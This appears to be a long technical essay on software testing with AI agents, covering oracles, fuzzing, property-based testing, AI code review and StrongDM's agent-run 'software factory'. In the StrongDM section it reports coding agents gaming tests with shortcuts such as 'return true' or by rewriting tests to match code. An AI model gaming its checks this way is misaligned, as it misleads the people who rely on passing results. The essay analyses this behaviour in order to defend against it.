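The assessors showed little agreement beyond chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two model-based assessors scored 0.20 when identifying false alarms and 0.12 when identifying real defects. Agreement between the rules and either model-based assessor was zero or slightly negative. Becker and colleagues argue that the assessors may notice different things and so complement each other, but the low agreement could also mean that some assessors' judgements are mostly noise.

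To decide between these explanations, the team checked whether the assessors scored alarms on changes that engineers had accepted differently from alarms on changes that they had rejected, withdrawn or reverted. Five of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction for the simpler method, but only one did for the intent-aware method. The assessors' scores therefore carry some information, but the evidence is weakest for the intent-aware method, which produces the most weak catches. Accepted changes can also contain bugs, and engineers abandon changes for many reasons, so these labels are only a rough guide.

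### Other ways to judge whether a change was intended

Researchers outside Meta have measured the same problem on public projects. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, which generates tests for a change, runs them on the code before and after it, and asks a model whether each difference fits the engineer's description. One change to the SciPy library was supposed to add support for another type of array, but it also altered the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers had accepted the change without noticing the different result.

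Pradel labelled 164 differences in behaviour by hand and found that 139 were intended. Asked a single question about each difference, GPT-4o-mini recognised 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Asking a series of more specific questions raised the share of correct alarms to 58% but lowered the share of unintended differences it caught to 60%. In separate testing of recent changes, Pradel reported 13 regressions to the developers, who confirmed 10.

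*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, ORION. Before generating tests, ORION uses a model to list which behaviours a change should preserve and which it should alter. One change to the video downloader yt-dlp was meant to handle broken video links, but its new check rejected working links too. A system that focused on the stated purpose would test only broken links. ORION's list also required that posts with working video links still be handled successfully, which led to a test that exposed the regression.

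On a benchmark of 77 faulty and 77 apparently sound changes, ORION detected 64% of the faulty ones, and 59% of its alarms were right. When the researchers removed the list and generated tests directly from the code change, detection fell to 26%. Claude Code, an agent that simply analysed each change, detected 42%, with 71% of its alarms right. In 11 of the 49 faulty changes ORION detected, its evidence did not match the regression developers had reported, so its success was partly accidental.

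Results were poorer on changes to a single function, where Fu and colleagues compared ORION with *PatchGuru* (2026), which turns a change's description into assertions. Using the same model, each system found 2 of the 12 regressions in the 33 changes that both could process.

### How many alarms are real

Neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate tells an engineer how likely an alarm is to be right. That also depends on how many changes are defective. Suppose that a share *d* of changes is defective, the system raises an alarm on a share *s* of the defective changes, and it raises an alarm on a share *f* of the sound ones. Real alarms then make up *ds* of all changes and false alarms make up (1 − *d*)*f*, so

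share of alarms that are real = *ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

If 1% of 10,000 changes are defective and the system detects half of them, it raises 50 real alarms. If it also raises an alarm on 4% of the 9,900 sound changes, it raises 396 false ones. Only 50 of the 446 alarms, or about 11%, are real, even though the system raises no alarm on 96% of sound changes. These rates are illustrative, because nobody knows how many defects Meta's system missed.

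| Defective changes | Defects detected | False alarms on sound changes | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 1% | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.4% | 56% |

Detecting every defect would less than double the share of alarms that are real. Testing only risky changes helps more, which is a good reason for Meta's targeting, and reducing false alarms helps most. To reach the 80% that Harman and colleagues propose, the system in the first row could raise only one false alarm for about every 800 sound changes. An assessor like Meta's would help but would still fall short of that target. If it discarded 70% of the 446 alarms without losing a real one, about 37% of the rest would be real.

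The calculation also shows why benchmark scores can mislead. Half of the changes in ORION's benchmark are faulty, and 59% of ORION's alarms there are real. Its scores imply 34 false alarms on 77 sound changes, or 44%. If only 1% of changes were faulty, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

In practice, ORION had a much lower false-alarm rate. On 1,459 recent changes to four Python projects, it raised 28 alarms, whereas a false-alarm rate of 44% would have produced more than 600. Maintainers confirmed eight of the 28 as bugs. Nine others concerned behaviour that later changes had already removed, so some of those may also have been bugs. False-alarm rates evidently vary widely between sets of changes, so a team would have to measure the rate on its own code.

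### Repairing every alarm

If the system in the worked example responded to every alarm with an automatic repair, it would edit the code 446 times, and 396 of those edits would be to sound changes. A repair that makes a failing catching test pass restores the old behaviour, so each of those 396 edits would undo something an engineer had done on purpose. Half of the real defects would still remain. The system would do more good than harm only if catching one defect outweighed about eight mistaken reversals.

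Even if a change in behaviour was unintended, restoring the old behaviour may be a mistake. Pradel found 30 changes with unintended effects, and 11 of them had fixed a bug by accident. In one case, a change meant to make the pandas library faster also stopped it from crashing on groups with missing values, so restoring the old behaviour would bring the crash back.

Repair agents often change code that doesn't need fixing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested agents on 200 bug reports whose fixes were already in the code. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the problem first, and telling it that it could leave the code unchanged, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 80.5%. But when an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete, the same instructions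 increased how often it left the code unchanged, from 71% to 81% of cases.

False alarms from catching tests may be harder for an agent to recognise than outdated bug reports. If a bug has already been fixed, the agent will find that the program works when it tries to reproduce the bug. But a mistaken catching test fails every time the agent runs it, and the agent can tell that the failure is harmless only if it knows what the engineer intended. At Meta, the engineer supplies that information by answering the message.

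## Searching for defects that nobody has reported

Catching tests miss any defect that was already in the program before the change. To find such a defect without a bug report, a system needs an input that triggers it and an oracle that detects the wrong result.

The implicit oracle can detect only violations of what *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls universal properties, such as never reading memory the program has already freed. A rule such as "Every voter can only vote once" is specific to voting software, so a general-purpose tool has no way to check for it.

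Five methods of searching get their inputs and oracles in different ways.

| Method | Inputs | Oracle | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Random alterations of earlier inputs | Usually a crash or memory error | Wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Property-based testing | Random values of a chosen kind | A rule that should hold for all of them | Mistakes that the rule allows, and inputs that rarely come up |
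| Symbolic execution | Values that a solver works out from the code | An assertion or a crash | Programs with too many possible paths |
| Comparing implementations | Anything that both programs accept | Disagreement between them | Mistakes that both share |
| Deterministic simulation | Random timing and faults | Assertions about the whole system | Faults that the simulator does not imitate |

### Fuzzing

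A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. It starts from a few samples, such as valid image files, and alters them at random by changing, deleting or joining pieces. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches a new part and alter it further, so they gradually reach code that purely random data almost never would. Testers usually add sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, because such errors don't always cause a crash.

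An agent can now do most of the setup for fuzzing. According to *who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent launched 16 parallel fuzzers against a compression library and ran them nearly 106 million times in one night. But no number of these runs would expose the faulty leap-year function, because it never crashes when given a year.

One remedy is to make the program crash when it produces a wrong result. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) describes doing this to web browsers, which keep each website in a separate process so that one site can't read another's data. It is hard to tell from outside a browser whether it has kept sites apart, so Drescher's team added two checks to the browser itself. Using these checks and a fuzzer that concentrated on unusual communication between sites, the team found four bugs in Chrome and Firefox.

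A fuzzer can also use such a check to choose its next inputs. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, which favours inputs that come closer to violating an assertion over inputs that only reach new code. Its developers report that it found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent systems on two benchmarks. Both projects depend on a person or a model first stating the right rule.

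### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, and a tool tries random inputs to find one that violates it. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) defines a property as a general fact about the system under test. The following test uses Hypothesis, a popular Python tool, to check the earlier rule that any 400 consecutive years must contain 97 leap years.

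```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=1583))
def test_leap_years_in_400(start):
    years = range(start, start + 400)
    assert sum(is_leap(year) for year in years) == 97
```

Hypothesis picks a starting year and the test counts the leap years from that year. The faulty function fails at once, because its count is always 100. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for the simplest input that still fails, which here is 1583.

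A property can be true but too weak to expose a defect. A correct leap-year function finds 97 leap years in every 400 years, but so does one that gives each year the answer for the year before. Checking that every leap year is divisible by 4 would catch the error. The random inputs must also include cases that trigger the defect. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses repeated values. Lists of distinct numbers would never reveal this defect.

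Programmers use property-based testing less than tests with fixed examples, largely because they find it hard to think of good properties. Language models can suggest them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties supported by what it read, and ran tests. It examined each failure before deciding whether to report a bug, and produced 984 reports.

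Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. With so small a sample, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share may be lower across all 984 reports, because the sample excluded the fifth that a model had scored lowest. The reviewers agreed only modestly before discussing their verdicts (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). A stricter scoring scheme helped, and 18 of the 21 reports it gave top marks were valid. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting.

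One of the bugs was in the numerical library NumPy, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that should never produce them. The maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also found that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function used the Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, put more work into reviewing the agent's findings than into reviewing its own code, to spare maintainers false reports.

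Even valid reports may not matter much. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondered whether cases that billions of users had never hit were important.

Maaz and colleagues could measure how many reports were right, but not how many bugs the agent missed. Jing and colleagues measured missed bugs by planting 365 faults in 40 Python libraries. The agents had each library's code, documentation and existing tests, and the tests all passed. A fault counted as found only if an agent wrote a test that distinguished the faulty code from the correct code.

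Models instructed to write property-based tests found between 42% and 83% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but with open-ended instructions to find and test a bug, it tended to stop after exposing one. Different models missed different faults, and the eight originally tested found 99.5% when their results from both kinds of instruction were combined. These rates are probably higher than an agent would achieve on ordinary software, because the researchers planted only faults that a property-based test could reach. They excluded, for example, display errors and failures that depend on the order of network messages.

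### Symbolic execution

Random inputs rarely satisfy a specific condition. If the leap-year function contained a special case for the year 3172, a tool that picked years at random from the first million would need about a million attempts on average to pick that year.

Symbolic execution works out the input from the code instead. The engine runs the function with an unknown in place of the year and records the condition for taking each path. At the exception, it splits the run in two, one for year = 3172 and one for every other year. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then supplies an input for each path.

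Given a rule, the engine can search directly for a violation. The faulty function returns True when the year is divisible by 4, but under the calendar's rules it should return False when the year is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The solver looks for a year that meets all these conditions and might return 1900. Without the rule, the solver can find a year for which the function returns True and another for which it returns False, but it can't determine whether either result is wrong.

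The main practical obstacle is the number of paths. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ paths, or more than a billion, and loops add more. Calls to outside services are another obstacle, because the engine can't turn the services' behaviour into conditions for the solver.

### Comparing two implementations

Python's standard library includes a correct leap-year function. A tester who runs it alongside the faulty one on random years will eventually try a year such as 1900, on which the two disagree. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends this approach for any algorithm, which means writing a slow but simple second version and checking that the fast version gives the same answers.

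One example is a bug in a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either "b" alone or any character followed by "abb". In the text "zabb" it should match the whole text, but the library returned only the final "b". The wrong answer causes no crash, and a general-purpose fuzzer without an oracle had missed it. matklad wrote a new fuzzer that found a different bug first, then this one. matklad acknowledges that this is weak evidence because they already knew what to look for.

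Two correct compilers can also produce different results from the same program, because the C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (Regehr and Livinskii, 2021) describes YARPGen, a generator that avoids this problem by writing random programs that contain no undefined operations. If two compilers produce different results from one of these programs, at least one compiler is wrong.

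SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a compiler fuzzer written by a language model. The person who commissioned it never looked at the code. The model ran the fuzzer and changed it after each discovery so it wouldn't keep finding the same bug. It also decided which instructions were free of undefined behaviour. That decision is part of the oracle, so a mistake in it could make a correct compiler look faulty.

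### Simulating timing and network faults

Some defects appear only with certain timing. For example, suppose two servers each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If the second server reads the counter before the first has written to it, both write back 6 and one update is lost. A tester who sees this once may be unable to reproduce it.

Deterministic simulation runs the whole system in an environment that controls the clock, network, disks and task order. A random number generator determines which messages to delay and which machines to stop. Its starting value, the seed, fixes every later choice, so a second run with the same seed repeats the failure. The oracle is usually a set of assertions, for instance that a counter equals the number of completed updates.

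The simulator can test the system only against the kinds of failure it imitates. If its disks never return damaged data, it won't show how the system handles damaged data. The software must also get its time, randomness and network messages from the simulator, which is easier to arrange from the start than to add later. According to matklad, TigerBeetle's developers designed the database and its simulator together.

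Antithesis sells a platform of this kind. Software Engineering Daily's *Software Verification in the Age of Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a way to find "rare, damaging bugs that normal testing would never catch". Antithesis sponsored that episode, so this is a vendor's claim, not independent evidence of how well the platform works.

A related method searches possible orders of events in a model of the software, without running the software. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant and caught a real, unfixed etcd bug* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rule for etcd, a database that servers use to coordinate their work, and that a checking tool found a sequence of events that broke the rule. The sequence matched a bug reported after Claude's training data ended, so Claude can't have learned about it in training. This is a single case, though, reported by the tool's developer.

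### Reading the code compared with running it

Each of these methods runs a program or calculates how it would run. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares two of them, fuzzing and symbolic execution, with methods in which a model mainly reads the code. The study concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks the often unstated rules for how it should work.

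The benchmark consisted of 21 old logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from another compression library, Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it stood before each fix and tried four methods:

- *Agentic code review.* The model reads the code and looks for flaws.
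- *Informal correctness proofs.* The model tries to prove that the code is correct, and a step that fails points to a possible bug. For the leap-year function, the argument would fail at century years that are not divisible by 400.
- *Fuzzing.* The model helps to set up a fuzzer and writes checks for it.
- *Symbolic execution.* The model directs a symbolic execution engine.

The informal proofs are arguments in the model's own words, whereas a program verifies the proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

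The researchers graded every method by behaviour. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the versions before and after the fix. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success. In some trials the researchers told the model which rule the bug violated, and in others it had to infer the rule from the code.

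| Method | Found with the rule withheld | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed by the engine |

The symbolic execution result also supports reading source code to find defects. Given the rule, the model identified 13 bugs while reviewing the code for symbolic execution, but the engine confirmed only two.

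Once the model knew the rule, it found nearly every bug by reading the code. Reading therefore failed in the other trials mostly because the model did not know what the program was supposed to do, which is the oracle problem again. Knowing the rule helped fuzzing much less, because a fuzzer must also produce an input that breaks the rule. The choice of projects may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage, because SQLite's and zstd's developers fuzz their software heavily and had probably already fixed many of the bugs that fuzzing finds easily.

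Reading code has also worked on software outside the benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code that had gone undetected through decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes how the database company Materialize has used agents since February 2026 to look for bugs in its existing code and in every proposed change that is ready for review.

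The number of bugs found depended heavily on the model. The researchers had nine models review code without being given the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Part of this rise may come from memory, since the bugs were public and newer models could have seen them in training. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models did remember some of them. The scores therefore probably overstate how much better the models have become at searching. Giving Mythos 5 the rule may have helped it recall a bug as well as find it.

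### New defects

An AI system can't have found a defect from memory if nobody knew about it. Code review found a flaw in a macOS program that runs with full administrative rights. Any user of the computer could have exploited it to take over system files and then the whole machine. Apple has since fixed it. Another flaw, in the open-source chip security project Caliptra, let an attacker replace a chip's firmware after the security check but before the chip loaded it.

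Informal proofs exposed more than 100 faults in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run inside the kernel. One fault, present since 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges. Claude also found several dozen faults in the Rust compiler, which is supposed to reject code that could misuse memory but accepted a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The verifier and the compiler act as oracles for other programs, so a fault in either can let a dangerous program pass.

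*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Rust fault had been there since 2019 and was still open on 3 December 2026. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and asked developers who knew the language to check the example before he reported it. Other candidates have not yet been checked in this way.

The searches found 316 bugs in the old versions of the benchmark projects, besides the 21 that the researchers were looking for. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of the 316, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

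### Whether anyone needs to read the code

Some teams let AI write code that no person reads, and judge the software only by what it does. Anthropic's results are evidence against searching for defects by behaviour alone, because the methods that relied most on reading code found far more defects than those that relied on running it. However, a model did the reading, so the results don't show that a person has to read the code.

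The benchmark still relied on behaviour, counting a bug only if an input produced different results in the faulty and corrected programs. That comparison isn't possible for a new defect, because no corrected version exists yet. Running the program can show what it does on the suspicious input, but someone still has to decide whether that is wrong, as the Rust developers did.

Reading the code can help a reviewer who already knows the rule find where the program breaks it. Models have written better tests when they couldn't see the code, because those that could see it took their expected answers from it. This suggests dividing the work between a model that derives the rules from the documentation alone and another that searches the code for violations. When Mythos 5 had to do both jobs from the code, its better method missed ten of the 21 bugs.

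A benchmark of 21 bugs is large enough to show that reading finds more bugs than fuzzing, since a result of 11 against 0 is very unlikely to be luck, but it is too small to rank the two reading methods. If the bugs were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate with the rule withheld would be about 32% to 72% for code review and 21% to 59% for informal proofs. But 17 of the 21 came from two projects, so they are not a random sample.

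The scores also don't account for false alarms. A model that submitted hundreds of harmless inputs and one that revealed a bug would score as well as a model that submitted only the revealing input. Some inputs may have revealed a bug by chance, but the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. Because all four projects are libraries that other programs call, the benchmark does not test whether a model can use reading to find failures that arise between services or over the many steps of a user's task.

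## Judging whole applications by user scenarios

A user's task often involves several programs. When a company hires someone, its permissions software may have to read the person's record in one service, create an account in another and grant access to the right folders in a third. Even if every program passes its own tests, the new employee can still end up locked out or able to read payroll records they shouldn't see.

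StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use which systems, has published a method for checking whole applications. Under its rules nobody reads the code, so the checks have to find every defect a reader would have found.

### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, started a three-person AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. The team's account, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and bars people from writing or reviewing code. People supply a description of the software, and agents write, run and revise the code. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the description can be as little as a few sentences or a screenshot. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, whose inner structure nobody tries to read. The team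 infers correctness only from the software's behaviour.

The team started with a rule against writing code by hand, but the agents did not get far until it added tests. The agents then began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. A leap-year function containing only that line passes a test for 2024. More tests of the same kind did not solve the problem, because an agent that can edit the codebase can rewrite a test to match the code as easily as it can fix the code.

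The team's answer was to judge the software by scenarios, each of which describes a user's task from start to finish. A scenario for permissions software might state that a new salesperson asks in Slack for the sales team's folder, can open it a few minutes later, and cannot open the payroll folder. McCarthy likens scenarios to a holdout set, data that researchers keep back during training to check whether a model has learned anything general. The team hides scenarios from the coding agents by storing them outside the codebase, but McCarthy writes only that they were "often" stored there, so the agents may have been able to see some of them.

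Much of the software that StrongDM's team builds contains agents, so the same request can produce different steps and wording each time, and a test for one exact output would reject many good runs. The team therefore replaced pass and fail with satisfaction, the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that a language model judges to have served the user.

McCarthy also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has "room for improvement", but does not report what StrongDM actually spent. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calculates that this target comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer. Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, found the method far less interesting at that price. A $200 monthly subscription had covered Willison's own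 experiments, though these did not include many simulated testers working day and night.

### Copies of Okta and Slack

Testing scenarios that involve Slack on the real service is difficult because Slack limits how many requests a customer can make, may treat large numbers of automated users as abuse, and is a bad place to test serious failures. StrongDM's team therefore built simulated services, working imitations that it calls digital twins, of Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira (which tracks tasks), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. With these six, the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour and replay any of them under the same conditions.

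Coding agents wrote the copies. As Willison understood the process, the team gave an agent the full public documentation of a service's programming interface, had it write an imitation as one self-contained program, and then had it add a simplified screen. Taylor later explained that, to keep the copies accurate, the team aimed for full compatibility with the most widely used client libraries for popular services, which are ready-made code that programmers use to communicate with those services. If a library written for the real Slack works unchanged with the copy, the copy accepts the library's requests and answers in the right form.

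StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compared each copy with the live service until they found no more differences. The live service acts as the oracle and, as in other comparisons of two implementations, the check covers only the requests that somebody tried. A client library might work perfectly with a copy of Google Drive that wrongly lets a suspended user open a file, because the answer would still be in the correct format.

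*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026), a later account from a member of StrongDM's team, lists among its failures a copy that slowly drifts from the real service's behaviour. Drift is worse in a system that repairs itself than in ordinary testing. If Okta changes and the copy doesn't, an agent may see a correct program fail against the copy and change the program to match, and satisfaction will rise as the real product gets worse. To notice this, a team has to keep comparing the copy with the live service.

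### Agents that operate the screen

Many scenarios depend on what a user sees and clicks. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game whose character jumps onto a platform and falls through it. The program runs, and a single screenshot may show nothing wrong, so a tester has to play the game to find the defect.

CUA-SWE is a benchmark that measures whether agents can use a running application while they repair it. It has 105 tasks: 36 on websites, 29 on games, 20 on mobile apps and 20 on DevOps, the work of configuring and monitoring running services. The agent receives an instruction and editable code. In the "code-only" condition it can read the code, run commands and write its own tests. In the "hybrid" condition it can also take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The same hidden tests grade the final code in both conditions.

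A language model drafted the tasks and people reviewed them. The grading tests for each task had to reject the original program, accept a reference repair, and reject plausible repairs that solve only part of the problem. In one web task, clearing a date field should remove the date, while typing an invalid date should leave the previous one in place. The tests must reject a repair that removes the date in both cases.

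The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models solved on a single attempt, first with code only and then with the screen as well.

| Model | Web | Games | DevOps | Mobile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 28 → 67 | 17 → 38 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 55 | 11 → 60 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 19 → 58 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 45 | 7 → 42 |
| Grok-4.6 | 31 → 56 | 10 → 17 | 0 → 65 | 0 → 30 | 10 → 42 |
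| Claude-Fable-5 | 19 → 47 | 14 → 17 | 5 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 11 → 40 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 8 → 0 | 7 → 3 | 0 → 40 | 0 → 35 | 4 → 20 |

These gains are concentrated in tasks where the application displayed a drawing, a reference card or other material that the agent needed, so an agent without access to the screen had not seen the requirements it was trying to meet. Where the instruction and the readable code defined the correct behaviour, access to the screen made almost no difference on average, although results varied a lot between models. The screen therefore helped mainly by showing agents what the application was supposed to do, rather than by helping them check their work.

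Some agents used the screen to check their repairs. In one graphical editing task, GPT-6-Astra fixed a resizing fault, dragged the object outside its frame, found that it could no longer select the object, and fixed that too. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 could have run the same check, but both submitted patches that fixed the resizing and left the selection broken.

An agent can operate an application, see nothing wrong and still leave a defect that a single mouse movement would reveal. Even GPT-6-Astra's submissions failed on a third of the web tasks. It solved 34.5% of the game tasks in all three attempts, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores may slightly understate how many patches were correct, because Wang and colleagues also required the agent to use its tools in the permitted way.

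### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose that an application completes *n* runs without a failure. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred clean runs put the failure rate below about 3%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. At StrongDM's speeds, 3,000 runs might take an hour. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a team would need three million clean runs, which would take about six weeks at that pace. Strictly speaking, the team would have to start again after every change to the code.

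Runs are seldom independent, though. Suppose that 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each. If a scenario either always succeeds or always fails, the team has 20 results and not 1,000, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Real repetitions fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 1,000 runs to about 170 and raises the limit to about 1.8%. Writing new scenarios therefore adds more evidence than repeating old ones. Different scenarios can be correlated too, because a single error in the copy of Okta can affect every run that logs someone in.

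The limit also applies only to the kinds of task that the scenarios represent. Suppose they cover 95% of what users do, and 3,000 clean runs have put the failure rate for those tasks below 0.1%. If the team knows nothing about the remaining 5% of use, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 5.1%, and more runs of the same scenarios would barely lower that figure.

An average score also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. An application that always fails one scenario in a hundred can score 99%. In permissions software, that scenario might be revoking a dismissed employee's access.

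### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the calculation assumes that someone can tell a good run from a bad one. StrongDM gives this job to a model, which will sometimes be wrong. Let *s* be the true satisfaction, *a* the probability that the judge accepts a good run, and *b* the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then

observed satisfaction = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

If 90% of runs serve the user, and the judge accepts 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, observed satisfaction is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. The software looks slightly worse than it is. A team that knows *a* and *b* can work backwards:

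*s* = (observed − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90.

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to judge a random sample of runs themselves, including runs that the model accepted. *b* is harder to estimate than it sounds because good software produces few bad runs. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 bad runs. If the judge had accepted four of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for *b* would be about 0.08 to 0.42. At *b* = 0.40, an observed score of 0.875 means a true satisfaction of about 0.86 instead of 0.90.

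In a factory, the judge's rejections also determine what the agents repair next. In this example, the judge rejects 12.5% of runs, and 36% of those rejected runs had served the user. If the agents improved the software until true satisfaction was 0.99, 86% of the runs rejected by the same judge would be good ones, so most of the remaining repair work would go into behaviour that was already right. Even a perfect application would score only 0.95, so the loop StrongDM describes, which continues until the scenarios pass and stay passing, would go on editing it.

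The 3/*n* rule also gives a looser limit when the judge makes mistakes. A judge that accepts a fifth of bad runs catches only 80% of failures, so the limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good runs would pass 100 runs in a row less than 1% of the time, even if the software were flawless, so such a record would be reason to suspect that the judge is more lenient than assumed.

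### Blind spots shared by builder and judge

The best-known objection to StrongDM's method is that models both write the code and decide whether it works. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School article largely about who is liable when such software fails, argues that testing is useful because a human tester makes different assumptions and mistakes from the person who wrote the code. It says these differences shrink when the same model does both jobs, and that more varied tests cannot be relied on to expose a blind spot shared by the writer and the tester.

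The article offers no measurements, but the formula above shows how much damage a shared blind spot could do. The probability *b* depends on which mistakes the builder makes. Suppose a team plants obvious faults in its software, finds that the judge accepts 20% of the bad runs, and keeps using that figure. The builder's real failures, however, all come from one misunderstanding of the requirements. The company needs a dismissed employee to be removed from a group in Okta and any open session to end, but the builder handles only the removal. The judge also checks only the removal, so *b* for these failures is close to 1.

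With *s* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.95 as before, observed satisfaction is now 0.855 + 0.10 = 0.955. When the team applies its correction with *b* = 0.20, it estimates satisfaction at just over 100%, even though one run in ten fails the user.

Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent makes cheating harder. Chauhan argues that a validator must stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that writes its own test will find a way to cheat. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that wrote tests without seeing the code also caught more faults. But hiding the scenarios doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the coding model and the validating model both had before they started.

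The protection also weakens with repeated use. Researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on a holdout set gradually fit the model to that set, even if the model never trains on it. A factory does something similar when it revises its software until the hidden scenarios pass, because the agents learn a little about the scenarios from each reported failure. A team could guard against this by keeping a second group of scenarios for a final check and never using their results to guide repairs.

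Using a different model as the judge helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose that each of two judges accepts 20% of bad runs and 95% of good runs, and that a run passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad runs and about 90% of good runs pass. If they always make the same errors, the second judge adds nothing. A team would need to know how often the second judge accepts a bad run that the first has accepted. Neither McCarthy nor Chauhan gives this figure.

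In the planted-fault benchmark of Jing and colleagues, different models missed different faults, which is some indirect evidence that models differ. That is encouraging for a team that wants to use several models to search for defects. It is weaker evidence about judging, because overlooking a fault is a different error from sharing a wrong assumption about what the owner wants. If every model has learned the same convention, they may all apply it to a company that does things differently.

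People can also write the scenarios themselves, which addresses the objection most directly. Someone who knows the business can specify that a dismissed employee's open session must end, and then it no longer matters what the models assumed. StrongDM's company blog lists the scenarios among the things that people define, but McCarthy's account shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models drafted at least some of them.

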